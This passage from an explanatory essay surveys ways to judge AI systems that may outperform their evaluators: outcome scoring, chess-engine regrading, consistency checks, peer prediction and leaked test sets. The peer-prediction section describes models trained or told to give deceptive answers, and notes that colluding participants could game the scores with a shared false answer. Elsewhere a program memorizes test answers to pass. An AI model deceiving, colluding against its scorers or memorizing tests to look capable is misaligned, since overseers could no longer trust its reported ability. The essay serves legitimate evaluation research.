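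The study measured a student exceeding its supervision, and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion of the moves. But the model learned from all of its teachers and surpassed each one individually, so the supervision as a whole was better than any one player's rating suggests. A rating of 1,500 is also ordinary for an amateur, and the experiment gives no reason to expect that the same method would produce play beyond the best humans.

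The result of a game is a standard that works at any level of ability. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, and a judge as skilled as they were might have marked it down. AlphaGo went on to win the game. The win is evidence of AlphaGo's strength, but it doesn't prove that the move was good, because players often win despite mistakes. Other outcomes have the same limit. A profitable company may have made terrible decisions, and a program that passes all its tests may still fail on inputs that nobody tested.

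### Forecasts

Events can grade predictions in much the same way. A forecaster gives a probability *p* to each of *n* events, and researchers wait to see which of them happen. The Brier score is

$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-o_i)^2,$$

where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they really believe. Researchers could train a student on a weaker forecaster's predictions, then compare both with events after the training ended. They would not need to follow the student's reasoning, and a student could earn a better score than any human forecaster.

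The main drawback is the amount of data needed. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 70% of the time, and one forecaster always predicts 70% while another always predicts 60%. The first forecaster's expected score is better by only 0.01, and that lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. Researchers can collect 340 questions about next month's prices or election results, but they would have to wait decades for a similar number of results about ten-year research programmes. Testing on past events is faster, but the student may have read about the outcomes during training.

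Forecasts can also be checked only against what happens. If a funder chooses between two research plans, events will eventually show how the chosen plan turned out but not how the other would have done, so they cannot directly confirm that the funder chose the better one. Researchers could carry out both plans, at twice the cost, but one might succeed by luck.

### Regrading by a stronger judge

Researchers who cannot grade a student's work today can keep it until a better judge exists. Chess has the longest record of such delayed grading, because players have written down their moves for centuries and computers can now analyse them.

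In *Computer Analysis of World Chess Champions* (2006), Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used the chess program Crafty to compare champions who had never played one another. Crafty searched twelve half-moves ahead in positions from world championship matches, and Guid and Bratko recorded how much worse it rated the champion's move than its own first choice. José Raúl Capablanca, champion from 1921 to 1927, had the smallest average loss. Critics objected that Crafty was weaker than many of the players it judged, so when a champion's move differed from Crafty's, the champion may have been right.

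Guid and Bratko replied in 2008 with Aritz Pérez, in *How Trustworthy is Crafty's Analysis of World Chess Champions?* They argued that a judge can rank players correctly without being stronger than they are. In their example, each position has one best move and ten inferior ones. Players A, B and C find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and so does the computer, 70% of the time. All four spread their mistakes evenly over the inferior moves. The computer then agrees with player A with probability

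$$0.7\times0.9+10\times0.03\times0.01=0.633.$$

The first term covers positions where both find the best move, and the second covers those where both make the same mistake. The computer agrees with B 56.6% of the time and with C 49.9%. All three figures are much too low, but their order is right. C also gets no advantage from being the player closest to the computer in strength.

This assumes independent errors. If the errors were nested, and the computer and the players chose the same wrong move whenever they both failed, the computer would agree with A 80% of the time, with B 90% and with C 100%, which reverses the ranking. The reply shows that a weaker judge can preserve a ranking, but whether Crafty did has to be tested empirically.

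Guid, Pérez and Bratko tested this by having Crafty search to different depths, in effect using weaker and stronger versions of the same judge. The players' scores changed with depth, but their ranking stayed largely the same where the differences between them were clear. An error built into Crafty could have affected the results at every depth, so other programs are a better test. Guid and Bratko later tried several, including the much stronger Rybka 3, and found broadly similar rankings.

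A stable ranking may still measure something other than ability. Capablanca was known for steering games towards simple positions, where mistakes are easier to avoid. Guid and Bratko therefore also estimated how complex each player's positions were. A student that chooses its own research problems could likewise make fewer mistakes by attempting easier ones.

People trust chess programs as judges because the programs have beaten other players, so the regrading ultimately rests on an external standard. A later judge of essays may have no comparable record. Regrading is still useful where people can check some of the disputed verdicts, as the mathematicians did when they compared two judges of olympiad answers. But it cannot settle whether today's strongest student is superhuman until a clearly more able judge exists, and by then there will probably be stronger students to grade.

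### Checking answers against one another

Researchers can also look for contradictions in a student's answers without knowing which answer is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tried this in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Swapping the colours in a chess position and mirroring the board leaves the side to move with the same chances, but the strong chess program Leela gave some equivalent positions very different evaluations. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to forecast sports records. A world record for the fastest time can only stay the same or fall, but GPT-4 sometimes predicted that one would go up and down over the years.

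Probabilities must also be consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event and 60% to its not happening should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and 60 cents for another that pays $1 if it doesn't. The two tickets would cost $1.20 and always pay $1 in total. The contradiction proves that at least one forecast is wrong, even if nobody could have predicted the event.

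Consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose a forecaster predicts the weather in Cairo from London's records. All of the probabilities come from real frequencies, so they obey every law of probability. The chances of rain and no rain add up to 100%, and rain with strong wind is never more likely than rain. The forecaster will still predict far too much rain, and comparing the forecasts with each other won't reveal the error.

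Consistency may still be useful as indirect evidence. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues found that language models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. They learned this by comparing the forecasts with actual outcomes. Researchers would need similar evidence before using consistency to rank students on work that no event or answer key can score, and the correlation could disappear if students were trained to be consistent.

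### Peer prediction

Peer prediction, described earlier, rewards a model whose answer helps a separate model, the expert, predict the other participants' answers. For participant *s*, with answer *A*<sub>s</sub>, the score is

$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\Big[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\Big],$$

where *t* runs over the participants and *j* over the experts. If reading the answer doubles the probability that an expert gives to another participant's answer, it earns log 2, or about 0.69 points. If it halves that probability, it loses the same amount.

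The method gives participants a reason to be honest even when nobody can check their answers. If the participants and experts begin with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant can raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected score. Qiu and colleagues extended the result to participants and experts with different beliefs. With enough of both from the same population, the most anyone could expect to gain by lying becomes as small as desired.

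Researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, from mathematics to law. The answers were known, but the method did not use them. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate, and then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the student's size, yet its scores worked better for training than the direct verdicts of a judge with 7 billion parameters.

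The peer prediction results for participants much larger than the expert measure how well the method detects dishonesty. Qiu and colleagues instructed some copies of the same model to answer honestly and others to deceive, then measured how well the scores separated the two groups. The separation improved as the participants became larger relative to the expert. Because the copies had the same underlying ability, this test could not show whether the method recognizes a more able student. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter expert scored versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally scored higher. That test is more relevant to the judge ceiling, though it used questions that people could already answer.

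An honest answer can also be wrong. The scoring rewards participants for reporting what they believe. If most of them believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, reading one "Sydney" helps the expert predict the others, so the mistaken answer can earn points. A participant that knows better could also help the expert by explaining that the capital is Canberra and that people often confuse it with Sydney, but answering only "Canberra" might not help. The proof considers only participants who lie on their own. If several agreed to give the same false answer, they could make one another easier to predict, a problem that Qiu and colleagues leave to further research. The scores are also relative, so they can rank a group of students but do not show how good any of them is.

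### When the student has seen the test

An external standard can't reliably measure a student's ability if the student has learned the answers in advance. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) asks what researchers can still learn from a test set that the model may have seen during training. A model could memorize every question on the test and be wrong about everything else.

Talwar proves that if researchers can only look at a model's answers to test questions, they can evaluate it accurately only if a fairly small set of inputs accounts for most of what the model will be asked. For example, suppose the *i*-th most common question has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², so that the most common question is four times as common as the second and nine times as common as the third. The hundred most common questions then make up at least 99% of the total, and a model that has memorized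 the answers to all hundred really will be right at least 99% of the time. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot, which passengers will constantly ask for the price of a monthly pass, so it doesn't matter whether the chatbot has seen that question before.

Open-ended work is different because two funders rarely want the same research plan. For such cases, Talwar lets the evaluator ask the model new questions without knowing the answers. Talwar uses self-correction, an idea from program testing that applies when the right answers to different questions have a known relationship.

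Consider a program that should double any number from 0 to 100, using clock arithmetic in which 0 follows 100. It has memorized the correct answers to ten test questions but triples every other number, so it gets full marks on the test. To find out what it would do with a test number *x* if it had not memorized the answer, an evaluator picks a random number *r* and computes

$$P(x+r)-P(r),$$

where *P* is the program's output. For a program that always doubled, this would be 2*x*. Here, at least 80% of the time, neither question is one of the ten the program has memorized, and the result is 3*x*. The evaluator compares this with the known answer, 2*x*, and discovers the problem without obtaining any new labels.

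The evaluator still needs the old labels, because a program that tripled every number instead of doubling it would also give perfectly consistent answers, and only a comparison with a correct label would reveal the error. The evaluator also has to know a rule that relates the correct answers to one another. For doubling, the answer for the sum of two numbers is the sum of their answers. Nobody knows a similar rule for research plans, and joining two excellent plans does not usually produce another excellent plan. The theory therefore applies to leaked test sets rather than to the unlabeled tasks that concern the judge ceiling argument.

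### Qualities that remain a matter of judgment

The mathematical manuscripts show that a correct verdict on a proof can leave much about the paper unjudged. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and would have thrown it away if he had received it as a journal editor. Another mathematician, Roland Bauerschmidt, called some of the papers "AI garbage", though Hector Pasten noticed that those he looked at cited other researchers better, according to Infobae. A Lean proof cannot settle a disagreement about how clear a paper is or whether its result matters. Judging a proof's originality is even harder than judging its correctness, according to Scientific American's coverage of First Proof, an earlier challenge in which AI systems attempted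 research problems.

In other fields, there may be no definite statement to prove. A reader can check an essay on whether a war was justified for false dates and invalid arguments, but its main conclusion depends on how the author weighs moral considerations, and no later event will settle it. The same is true of legal opinions and of advice about which risks a society should accept. A student might reason about such questions better than any person or model does, and a judge with less insight could mistake the better reasoning for eccentricity.

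Advice that succeeds by preventing something is also hard to score. If an engineer recommends a costly safety system for a plant and no accident follows, the system may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger. Researchers could compare accident rates across thousands of similar plants with and without the system, but a plan for an unprecedented project has no comparison group.

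Researchers can often separate the parts of such work that an external standard can grade from the parts it can't. In a research plan, for example, they can check the calculations, run the code, and eventually score the predictions. Someone still has to decide how much each part counts and whether the question is worth ten years of work.
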